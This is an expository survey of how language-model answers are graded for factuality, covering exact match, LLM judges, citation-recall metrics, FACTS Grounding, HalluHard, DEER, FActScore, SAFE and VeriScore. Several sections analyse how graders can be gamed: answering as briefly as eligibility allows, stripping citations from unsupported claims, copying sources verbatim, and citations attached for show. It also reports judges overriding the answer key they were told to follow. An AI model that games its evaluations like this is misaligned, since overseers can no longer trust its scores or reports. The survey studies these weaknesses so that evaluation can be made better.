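Benchmarks for factual questions usually supply a short list of acceptable answers. The simplest grader, *exact match*, accepts an answer only if its wording matches one on the list. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues regraded systems' answers by hand and found that exact match seriously understated the accuracy of every system. The gap was largest for language models because they phrase answers freely. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored far below the best systems of the time under exact match, but about level with them when people graded the answers. More than half of the wrongly rejected answers meant the same as a listed one.

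A language model judge that sees the list of reference answers can recognize a paraphrase, but it has more trouble with a correct answer that isn't on the list. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied this problem using EVOUNA, a public collection of answers from five systems, with each answer labeled by whether it agrees with the reference answers. They had annotators look up the facts for 400 of the answers and estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are wrong. Matching the reference answers is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but failing to match them is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

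Judges tend to treat a mismatch with the reference answer as an error, even when the answer is correct. In a small earlier sample, Feng and colleagues found 26 factually correct answers that were labeled incorrect in EVOUNA. Judges that saw only the reference answers gave them average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also received retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

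Letting judges answer "cannot judge" did not solve the problem. Feng and colleagues tested four earlier graders and found that between 79% and 89% of the answers given this verdict were correct. Counting those verdicts as failures in a benchmark would mostly penalize correct answers.

### How missing answers distort a choice between confidence methods

Developers also use graded answers to decide how far to trust a model's stated confidence. That confidence might be 95% on answers that are right only 80% of the time, so developers fit a correction to a set of graded answers. They then compare the *Brier scores* of the corrected and uncorrected figures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

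A wrong grade can reverse that comparison. One correct answer in the study had a stated confidence of 1.00, which the correction lowered to 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong because its wording was not on the list. With an outcome of 0, the squared errors are 1.00 for the stated confidence and 0.52 for the corrected one, so the correction looks much better. With the true outcome of 1, the stated confidence has the lower error, at 0 compared with 0.08.

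Feng and colleagues derive the general rule. Let *a* and *b* be two confidence methods, and let *D* be the Brier score of *a* minus that of *b*. Then

*D* (grader's labels) − *D* (true labels) = −2 × average of (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)(*s* − *y*)

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the two methods' confidences in an answer, *s* is the grader's score and *y* is the truth. A grading error matters only where the methods disagree, and rejecting a correct answer always helps the less confident method. If a grader makes errors in both directions, they may partly cancel. In the main experiment, exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones, so every error favored lower confidence.

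That experiment used 300 questions from three datasets, with answers from two models. Feng and colleagues fitted and chose the confidence methods using exact match, then tested the choices on 141 held-out answers that people had labeled correct or incorrect. Scored by exact match, the chosen methods improved the Brier score by 0.239 over the models' own stated confidence, but scored by the human labels, they made it worse by 0.103. If a system gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen methods would let through 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and only 8 fewer wrong ones, so the gaps in the key would have made the system decline questions it could answer.

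The size of the effect is uncertain. On 255 new questions, the chosen method was worse by only 0.017 under human labels, and the confidence interval included zero. Language model judges were less misleading than exact match. Across all the main experiment's answers, every judge tested favored the same method as the human labels, although some favored the wrong method within individual datasets.

### Checking the key first, then the facts

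FactForm, a grader built by Feng and colleagues, accepts a match with the reference answers and looks for other evidence only when there isn't one. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note. The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program converts the entries into a score.

FactForm combines referral with partial credit for answers that neither the key nor the note settles. An answer that matches the key gets 1. Otherwise, it gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, the judge uses its own knowledge, and the answer gets 0.75 if the judge rates it correct, 0.5 if the judge is unsure and 0 if the judge rates it wrong. A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score by three quarters, even if the answer matches the key. The judge's overall estimate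 of how likely the answer is to be correct has a 10% weight in the final score.

The final test used 998 new answers, of which people labeled 400. The table shows how much credit each grader wrongly withheld from correct answers and wrongly gave to incorrect ones, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers | Average of the two |
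|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Looking for a listed answer anywhere in the response | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| Yes-or-no judge with the reference answers | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

FactForm had the lowest average error of the nine graders tested, but it gave wrong answers more credit than the yes-or-no judge did. The lower average error may justify this in a benchmark, but the extra credit would matter more in a training reward.

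The retrieved facts account for only part of the gain. Without them, FactForm's average error rose to 0.087, still below that of every judge that had only the reference answers. FactForm's advantage came entirely from answers that EVOUNA had marked incorrect. The yes-or-no judge did better on answers EVOUNA had marked correct, so FactForm adds little when the answer key is complete and current. FactForm cost about a third of a cent per answer, roughly four times as much as an ordinary judge.

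All the main figures come from one judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's average error was no longer lower than that of the other graders. Better grading also did not clearly lead to a better choice of confidence method. In a check on the new answers, FactForm narrowly failed to identify the method that ranked best under the human labels, as did most of the other graders.

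### When the key contradicts what the judge believes

FactForm falls back on the judge's own knowledge only when the key and the note don't settle an answer. Ordinary judges may use their own knowledge even when the key is clear. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers to questions from four datasets with false ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, Gianluigi Buffon was replaced with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, a random name. The judges were told to follow the key they were given, and they graded two answers, one that agreed with the original key and one that agreed with the false key.

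Many did not. The table shows how often each judge graded correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the effect was generally strongest.

| Judge | Original key | Random false key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The models most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the false key. Plausible replacements usually caused smaller drops than random ones, though GPT-4o still fell by 22 percentage points on SciQ. GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on any dataset. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

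Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge's own answer to the question as the replacement. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, which suggests that the judges could follow the instructions but went wrong because they disagreed with the key. They followed the key more readily on facts that change quickly, where their own beliefs were probably weaker.

Better prompts helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key reduced its loss on SciQ with random replacements from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66, although the same prompt helped with plausible replacements. The written reasoning seems to have given the judge more opportunity to reject an absurd key.

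GPT-5's results suggest that the problem is shrinking. *Task Matters* (2025), however, describes GPT-4o rejecting an answer that matched the key but was factually false, and warns that newer models may be no safer. Its evidence about the newer GPT-5.2 comes from tasks other than grading, so the direct tests by Lee and colleagues should count for more.

A judge that rejects a false key breaks its instructions but is right about the facts. Real keys contain errors, and some training methods let a model dispute them. A judge that always obeys the key can miss faults, as *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows. Four judges checked whether answers relied on up-to-date documents, using the texts and a separate record of the documents' status. The record had gaps, and some faults could be found only in the texts. When the prompt presented the record as authoritative, all four judges caught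 fewer of those faults and usually passed the answer without comment. An instruction to trust the key is therefore safest when the key is complete.

### Judges with outdated knowledge

The judge's knowledge ends with its training data, so a true statement about a later event may look made up. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 and 49% on more recent ones. However, these figures don't separate true claims that the model rejected from false ones that it accepted.

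Research on academic citations gives clearer evidence that judges reject true claims. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked language models to spot fabricated references without searching. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in the main test set, which were mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of real references from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 60% and 89% of the more recent references.

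Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the most recent training data, flagged only 12% and 7% of the recent papers. They may have seen those papers in training, or they may be better at recognizing the limits of their knowledge; Kim and colleagues could not fully separate the two. Reminding models of their training cutoff reduced false alarms, but mostly because the models then gave no verdict.

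False alarms matter more when fabrication is rare. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 citations, of which 20 are fabricated. A judge that flags 41% of real papers will wrongly flag about 400 genuine citations, and one that flags 76% will wrongly flag about 745. Using such a judge as a training reward would teach a model to avoid citing recent work.

Giving the judge a search tool can increase false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up papers in three databases, its false alarm rate on the main test set rose to 48%. Sonnet 4.6's rate roughly tripled, to 43%, when it could call a citation-checking program. The models tended to flag a paper as soon as one lookup found no match, although each database covers only part of the literature and may be slow to add new papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a citation only if several databases lack it or its details conflict with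 a record, and having a person check any citation missing from just one database.

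## Answers held to a supplied document or a cited source

The graders in the last section try to find out whether an answer is right. A stricter kind of grader checks only whether each claim has support in a single supplied document or in the pages that the answer cites. It penalizes claims that these sources don't settle, so even a true claim earns nothing without their support.

### A two-step test for attribution

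Rashkin and colleagues built their "According to P, s" test into a two-step rating procedure called *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). Raters first read the model's output and any earlier conversation, and say whether they can understand all of the output. They don't see the source yet, because it might help them fill in something the output left unclear. If they can understand the output, they then read the source and say whether it supports all of the information in the output, so one unsupported detail fails the whole output.

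The first step is needed because a sentence's meaning often depends on what came before it. "He was 25 years old" makes no checkable claim by itself, but it does after a question about George Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* came out. In reply to the same question, "the band was The Beatles" fails the first step because nothing shows which band it refers to.

The second step is strict. In one conversation, a user asked which musical "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from, and the reply said it was from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The source, a passage about Liverpool's football club, named the musical but not the year, so raters marked the reply as not attributable, although the year is right. In another case, three of five raters rejected an answer about Ann Veneman because the document gave only her surname.

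The test does not measure relevance. When asked what era the British Invasion in music happened in, a model listed the bands at its forefront, and the answer passed because the source supported the list.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Rating a summary this way took people more than four minutes on average, even after practice. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated a similar check for answers that cite several sources. Its benchmark, ALCE, gives a model a question and a large collection of 100-word passages from Wikipedia or the web. The model can cite up to three passages for each sentence. A smaller language model then judges whether the cited passages support the sentence.

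*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, taken together, fully support them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are useful. A citation scores zero if the sentence's cited passages together don't support the sentence, or if the citation is irrelevant, meaning that its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it.

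Suppose a model uses four passages to explain when the United States broke away from Britain. Passage 1 reports the vote for independence. Passage 2 describes the colonists' grievances. Passages 3 and 4 give the date of the Treaty of Paris, but neither mentions who negotiated it.

| Sentence in the answer | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776. | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 for passage 1, 0 for passage 2 |
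| The two sides signed the Treaty of Paris on September 3, 1783. | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 for each |
| Benjamin Franklin helped negotiate the treaty. | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Congress ratified the treaty in January 1784. | None | 0 | No citation to score |

Citation recall is 50% (two of four sentences) and citation precision is 60% (three of five citations). Passage 2 scores zero because passage 1 supports the sentence without it. Passages 3 and 4 both count, although either would be enough alone, because Gao and colleagues did not want to penalize extra sources that support the sentence. All four sentences are true, but the last two lower the model's score as much as fabricated sentences would.

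The rules also allow for support spread over several passages. If one passage gave Harrison's date of birth and another gave the album's release date, neither alone would support the claim that he was 25. Both citations would still count, because the claim would lose its support if either were missing.

Human raters agreed with 85% of the automated check's decisions about recall and 78% of those about precision. The check is weakest on partial support. It marks a passage that supports half of a sentence as irrelevant if the other citations cover the whole sentence, although a human reader might find the passage useful. Human raters agreed with only 66% of its decisions that a citation was irrelevant.

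Researchers still use the two measures. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) applied them to models trained to cite, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapted them to sources that include more than text.

### FACTS Grounding

ALCE lets a model choose which passages to cite, while FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark, restricts it to one document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 tasks written by people, with 859 kept private to protect the leaderboard. Each task combines a document, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. In one task, the user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for people who clean skyscrapers for a living.

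The documents cover fields such as finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. They average about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and run to 32,000. Jacovi and colleagues left out tasks that need creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. Scoring then has three steps:

1. Judges decide whether the response is eligible, meaning that it adequately addresses the request. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate.
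2. Three judges separately decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate. The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
3. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses it finds accurate, and the final score is the average of the three. The panel combines models from three companies because judges tend to favor their own output.

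The eligibility check stops a model from scoring close to 100% by saying almost nothing. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's annual report fully supports this response, but the response gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

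But the check sets only a minimum. A response that barely passes can score as well as a thorough one, and the thorough one has more chances to fail because it makes more claims. Suppose each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported. A response with 10 claims would then pass 82% of the time, and one with 40 claims would pass 45% of the time. The safest strategy is therefore to write the shortest response that still counts as an answer.

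The original judges were also lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on about 400 human-labeled responses. With the prompts chosen for the benchmark, the judges passed between 32% and 56% of the responses that contained unsupported claims, and failed between 5% and 17% of the fully supported ones. Only about one response in eight had an unsupported claim, so the first range is a rough estimate. Even so, a high score could partly reflect unsupported claims that the judges missed.

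*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first leaderboard with 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark that December, with the same tasks but new judges. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, because changing the judges can change a model's score even if its responses stay the same.

### True statements that fail the test

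The main objection to the strict rule is that it treats true additions as errors. Human writers often make such additions. Rashkin and colleagues had raters examine 200 summaries that CNN and *Daily Mail* journalists had written for their own articles. Of the summaries that the raters could understand, only 54% were fully attributable to the article. The figure was 99% for a system that copied sentences from the article.

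One journalist's summary said the football club Blackpool was bottom of its division, which the article did not mention. Rashkin and colleagues suggest the journalist assumed sports readers would already know this. On this measure alone, the copying system scores far higher as a summarizer than the journalists do.

The objection has less force if most additions are false, because a strict grader will then rarely punish a true one. Most were false in the machine-written summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, more than 70% of which contained hallucinations, mostly extrinsic ones. But in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) used a newer summarizer and found that much of the hallucinated content was true. They argued that it could give readers useful background.

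The two studies counted hallucinations differently, so they do not prove a trend. But as models' factual knowledge improves, more of their additions will presumably be true, and a strict grader will more often penalize correct statements.

The same problem affects answers to questions. One part of ALCE uses questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the key points in the reference answers when it answered from memory, but 12.0% when it had five retrieved passages. A program then added citations to the answers from memory by attaching the most similar passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 15.5% for these answers and 51.1% for the answers based on passages. Gao and colleagues found that the answers from memory were often correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage. A grader that looked only at citations would therefore score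 the less informative answers higher.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a user who asks for an answer from a document wants that limit enforced. A tenant who asks how much notice a lease requires needs to know what that lease says. If the lease gives no notice period and the model supplies the usual one, the answer misreports the lease, even if the figure is right for most leases. Every FACTS Grounding task includes an instruction to answer only from the supplied document, so adding a true fact from elsewhere violates it.

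In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) see this as a weakness of document-only tests. Such tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions, so they may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. A low score can mean that a model makes things up or that it adds things it knows from outside the document. Both are failures for a user who asked for answers from the document only, but a user who just wanted a correct answer would object only to the first. The reply therefore justifies the rule when the user has asked for it, but not its use as a general measure of truthfulness.

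### References that don't exist and references that don't help

HalluHard prompts models to back up their factual claims with citations, then checks those citations. It does not supply a document. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, medical guidelines, academic research and coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation.

Models rarely cite sources in coding answers. In other domains, an automated judge extracts claims from the answers, searches for the cited works and reads their full text where it can. For each claim, it judges separately whether the reference exists and has the right details, and whether its content supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either verdict is negative.

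For example, one model claimed that SimpleQA, the question set described earlier, covers "time-sensitive knowledge," and cited a real paper on it. The reference passed, but the content failed because, according to the paper, the answers should not change over time. A judge that only looked up the title would have missed the error.

The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred on the research questions, with and without web search.

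| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search eliminated most of the bad references, but many of the real ones still did not support the claim. Averaged over all four subjects, search cut the hallucination rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. On legal questions, however, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%). Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates are out of date.

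The rates also do not measure how many claims were false. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as hallucinated, and a model without search has to recall its references from memory. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators about content 88% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

The choice of sources may explain part of the gap between the two models. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results. A model could therefore score higher by citing an encyclopedia entry it can read rather than the paper the claim comes from.

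### Claims without a citation

HalluHard's judge extracts only claims that come with a reference, so a model can avoid a check by leaving the citation out. In a long research report, this would leave much of the text unchecked, because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report-writing tasks, deals with this by sorting claims into six types.

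| Type of claim | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| A: has its own citation | Checks the cited source |
| B: relies on a source cited elsewhere in the same section | Finds that source and checks it |
| C: relies on a source cited in an earlier section | Finds that source and checks it |
| D: repeats the report's own content | Does not check it |
| E: needs no citation, such as common knowledge | Does not check it |
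| F: needs a source but has none | Does not check it |

Suppose a report cites a source for the claim that a type of solar cell has passed 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence, which has no citation, attributes that efficiency to layering different materials. The checker traces the second claim back to the first and tests it against the same source. If the report then claims that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, and no source in the report is relevant to that claim, the claim is type F.

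In the reports that Han and colleagues analyzed, only 62.5% of the claims of types A to C had their own citation. Tracing uncited claims back to earlier sources raised the checkable share to about 91%.

DEER treats type F claims differently in two of its scores. *Claim factuality* is the share of claims of types A to C that their sources support, so it excludes type F claims. *Evidence coverage* is the share of all claims that belong to types A to C, so each type F claim lowers it, as do repetition and common knowledge.

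Readers need to consider the two scores together. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, of which 80 are of types A to C and 60 have real support. Its claim factuality is 75% and its evidence coverage is 80%. If the writer deletes the citations from the 20 unsupported claims, and no other source in the report covers them, they become type F. Claim factuality then rises to 100%, although the report still makes the same unsupported claims. Only the fall in evidence coverage to 60% indicates the problem.

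Other benchmarks for research reports treat uncited sentences differently. According to Han and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench ignores them, ResearcherBench counts them as ungrounded, and ReportBench checks them with a web search followed by a vote.

DEER's checker seems to err on the strict side. In its final configuration, it correctly judged 77% of the claims in a test set where sources supported 82 claims and failed to support 5. That leaves about 20 errors. At most 5 of them could be unsupported claims that it accepted, so it must have rejected about 15 or more supported ones.

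### What the rule teaches

A model trained to satisfy a strict grader could learn to copy its sources, because copying scores well. When Gao and colleagues submitted the top search result as the answer and cited it as its own source, citation recall and precision were both 99.4%. ChatGPT's recall was 73.6%. Their benchmark, ALCE, also scores correctness and fluency to catch copying, but the copied passage covered 35.1% of the expected short answers, not far below ChatGPT's 40.4%, so only the fluency score clearly revealed the problem.

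Some evidence also comes from training. Rashkin and colleagues compared two versions of a small language model that held conversations based on Wikipedia sentences. Developers had steered one version toward faithful replies, partly by favoring words that appear in the source. Raters found 92% of the steered version's understandable replies attributable, compared with 40% for the ordinary version. But when a user asked about a good age to have children, the steered version replied that "a good parent may be referred to as a 'good parent'."

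The rule might also discourage synthesis. A conclusion drawn from several sources may not appear in any of them, so stating it is riskier than repeating one source. The evidence is mixed. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, had models answer questions about video and audio and cite the moments that supported their claims. Requiring citations reduced accuracy on simple recognition tasks but helped on more complex ones. Methods that produced the citations separately from the reasoning raised the citation score by an average of 9.6 points, but often made answers to complex questions less accurate.

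Han and colleagues found a similar trade-off in research reports. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's score for the integrity of its information rose from 2.3 to 6.9 out of 10, but its score for sound analysis fell from 5.7 to 5.1. They suggest that outside material can blur a report's argument. This comparison shows the effect of giving a model search, not of training it under a strict rule.

A grader can reduce the pressure by not requiring a citation for every sentence. Wan and colleagues score only sentences that describe something a viewer could see or hear, and exempt those that draw conclusions. The grader then has to tell the two kinds apart, and their best automated method for doing so had a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

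Models often attach citations for show. In HalluHard's content failures, the reference looks right but does not support the claim. Wan and colleagues also found wrong citations under correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of the questions from one video collection correctly, but people rated its citations only 25 out of 100 in a small sample. Neither study shows that strict grading caused this, because neither compared models before and after training under strict grading.

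The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automated citation recall. On one set of factual questions, in the sample that people also rated, the automated score rose by 8.6 points but the human score rose by only 4.6. On the Reddit questions, the automated score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9. Correctness did not improve on either set. Part of the automated gain therefore came from answers that scored higher without being better supported. Choosing the best of four answers is also a mild form of selection compared with thousands of training updates.

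## Fact scores that count unsupported claims as wrong

FACTS Grounding fails a whole response over one unsupported claim. A partial score is more informative for a long answer that mixes true and false details, and often there is no supplied document to check such an answer against. Graders usually check these answers claim by claim and report the share of claims that passed, a method researchers call *extract-then-verify* or *decompose-then-verify*. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore are three well-known versions, and all three count a claim as an error if their sources cannot settle it.

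Suppose a model writes a short biography of an invented architect: "Marta Lind is a Swedish architect, born in Uppsala in 1961. She designed Norrby Library, which opened in 1998 and is the loveliest building in town. As a student, she worked in a bakery." A grader could split it into eight claims:

| Claim | What the grader finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lind is Swedish | An encyclopedia page agrees | Supported |
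| Lind is an architect | The page agrees | Supported |
| Lind was born in Uppsala | The page agrees | Supported |
| Lind was born in 1961 | The page gives 1963 | Contradicted |
| Lind designed Norrby Library | The page agrees | Supported |
| The library opened in 1998 | The page agrees | Supported |
| The library is the loveliest building in town | No evidence could settle this | Uncheckable |
| Lind worked in a bakery as a student | Nothing either way | Unsettled |

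Five of the eight claims have support, so a grader that counts everything else as wrong gives the biography 62.5%. Dropping the opinion about the library would raise the score to 71% (5 of 7), and also dropping the claim about the bakery would raise it to 83% (5 of 6).

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write biographies and checked them against English Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

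supported claims ÷ all claims

and a model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it writes. Refusals don't count. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the information in Wikipedia doesn't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions.

People labeled the claims in biographies that three early systems wrote about 183 subjects. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The label "not supported" covered both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it has no evidence for.

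One unsettled claim can also lower a model's score twice. In a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia, annotators found no support for the claim that she appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. They then marked the claim that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show as "irrelevant" because it depended on the unsupported one. Irrelevant claims lower the score because they stay in the denominator. On average, 50.0% of ChatGPT's results were supported claims, 27.5% unsupported claims, 8.3% irrelevant claims and 14.2% refusals. The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the total for all three kinds of claim.

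Min, Krishna and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that had been labeled "not supported". A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. The researchers classed another 7 as "page-level contradiction", which mostly meant that Wikipedia did not mention something it would have mentioned if it were true. One of these claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, and the only evidence against it was that his Wikipedia page did not say so. Few biographies list every donation, so the claim was unsettled.

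The remaining 10 were mostly opinions and annotation errors. In the annotation errors, the support was typically on a Wikipedia page other than the subject's.

Labeling by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min, Krishna and colleagues also built an automated version. It retrieves five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page and has a language model answer "True or False?" for each claim. The model can't answer that the passages don't settle the claim, and it may guess instead. One judge accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. With ChatGPT as the judge, most errors were unsupported claims that it accepted. In a sample of 30 errors, 70% involved passages with no direct evidence for or against the claim. FActScore is defined to count unsettled claims as wrong, but its automated version sometimes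 accepts them by mistake.

### SAFE and the recall term

Factual precision does not measure how many facts an answer contains. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores in 2023, although GPT-4 included about 61 facts in each biography and ChatGPT 37. Min, Krishna and colleagues acknowledged the problem and recommended reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate alongside the score.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues added a quantity term to the score itself. Their grader, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, and runs a series of searches for each remaining claim, basing each new query on the results so far. It then labels the claim "supported" or "not supported", again using "not supported" for claims it cannot settle.

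Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer and *N* the number of unsupported ones. *K* is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then

precision *P* = *S*/(*S* + *N*)

recall *R* = *S*/*K*, capped at 1

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

and the score is zero if *S* is zero. Bang and colleagues summarize results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@K of only 73.5% with *K* set to 64. Those two figures imply that it gave around 39 supported facts per answer.

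The recall term softens the penalty for unsettled claims. If the Lind biography keeps all eight claims and *K* is 7, precision is 5/8, recall is 5/7, and F1@K is 67%. As long as an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*S* + *N* + *K*). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the chance that the grader finds support for it is more than half the current score. For the Lind biography, that threshold is 33%, compared with 62.5% under FActScore, where the threshold is the current precision.

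If the model knows another true fact about Lind, and the grader's sources cover 40% of such facts, stating it would raise the expected F1@K but lower the expected FActScore. The lower threshold is a drawback on well-documented subjects, where the grader finds support for nearly every true claim, because a guess that is only 35% likely to be true also raises the expected F1@K. Once the answer has *K* supported claims, recall is at its maximum, so the threshold rises to roughly the current precision.

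The choice of *K* therefore matters and is partly arbitrary. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often set it from the number of claims their own grader extracts, so splitting sentences more finely also raises the target. A model can also keep adding supported trivia beyond *K* without lowering its score. *VeriFact* (2025) includes a benchmark that measures recall against lists of facts an answer should contain, taken from human-written answers and strong models. On that benchmark, models with high precision did not always have high recall.

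Searching the web instead of Wikipedia may matter less than expected, at least on the subjects in SAFE's own question set. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a rerun of SAFE with Wikipedia in place of Google. The two versions' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But a high correlation could still hide a constant gap. If switching to Wikipedia added exactly two unsupported claims to the count for every answer, the counts would still correlate perfectly.

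### What VeriScore's filter removes

FActScore and SAFE try to check every statement in a text, including those that no evidence could settle. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a model explaining to a layperson why beetroot is red. SAFE extracts six claims from the answer, including that the pigment betacyanin is "like a superhero cape". VeriScore extracts four, leaving out the cape comparison and a similar remark about a "special helper". One of the four, that betacyanins are a type of anthocyanin, is false. If the grader found support only for the other three, precision would be 50% with SAFE's list and 75% with VeriScore's.

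VeriScore's filter keeps claims that describe a single event or state and that someone could check against a reliable outside source. It leaves out opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal experiences. The extracting model reads up to three sentences before each sentence and one after, so it can replace "she" with a name. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the verifier the titles, links and snippets of up to ten results.

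To test the filter, three annotators compared SAFE's and VeriScore's claim lists for 120 texts, including biographies, forum answers and fiction. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. SAFE's lists contained trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and near-duplicates, including four separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The check might have removed some of the bad claims, but they found that it also discards good ones.

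The filter repairs the score for the opinion about Norrby Library, but not for the bakery. VeriScore's verification step distinguishes supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims, but the final score merges the last two into "unsupported" and uses F1@K, with *K* set to the median number of claims in models' answers on that type of question. Song and colleagues merged the labels because their annotators found so few contradictions. The annotators checked 320 claims against the search results:

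| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive, evidence missing | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive, evidence conflicting | 7 | 2% |

Of the 144 claims that VeriScore would call unsupported, the evidence therefore contradicted only 9 and was inconclusive for the other 94%. A low VeriScore could mean that a model makes things up, or that it writes about things that ten search snippets don't cover. This is a particular concern because researchers have also used VeriScore as a training reward.

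Inconclusive claims tended to be long or to connect facts. One model wrote that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but few pages will confirm that the victory strengthened the reputation. Another claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Song and colleagues searched extensively and found nothing for or against it. A model that explains causes and connections will make more claims of this kind than one that lists names and dates.

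### Snippets and whole pages

Some claims are unsettled only because the grader reads too little. Wan, Tan and colleagues found that the search snippets most graders use average 24 words, while the full web pages average about 7,050. They argue that snippets often force a grader into an inconclusive verdict when the full page contains the answer.

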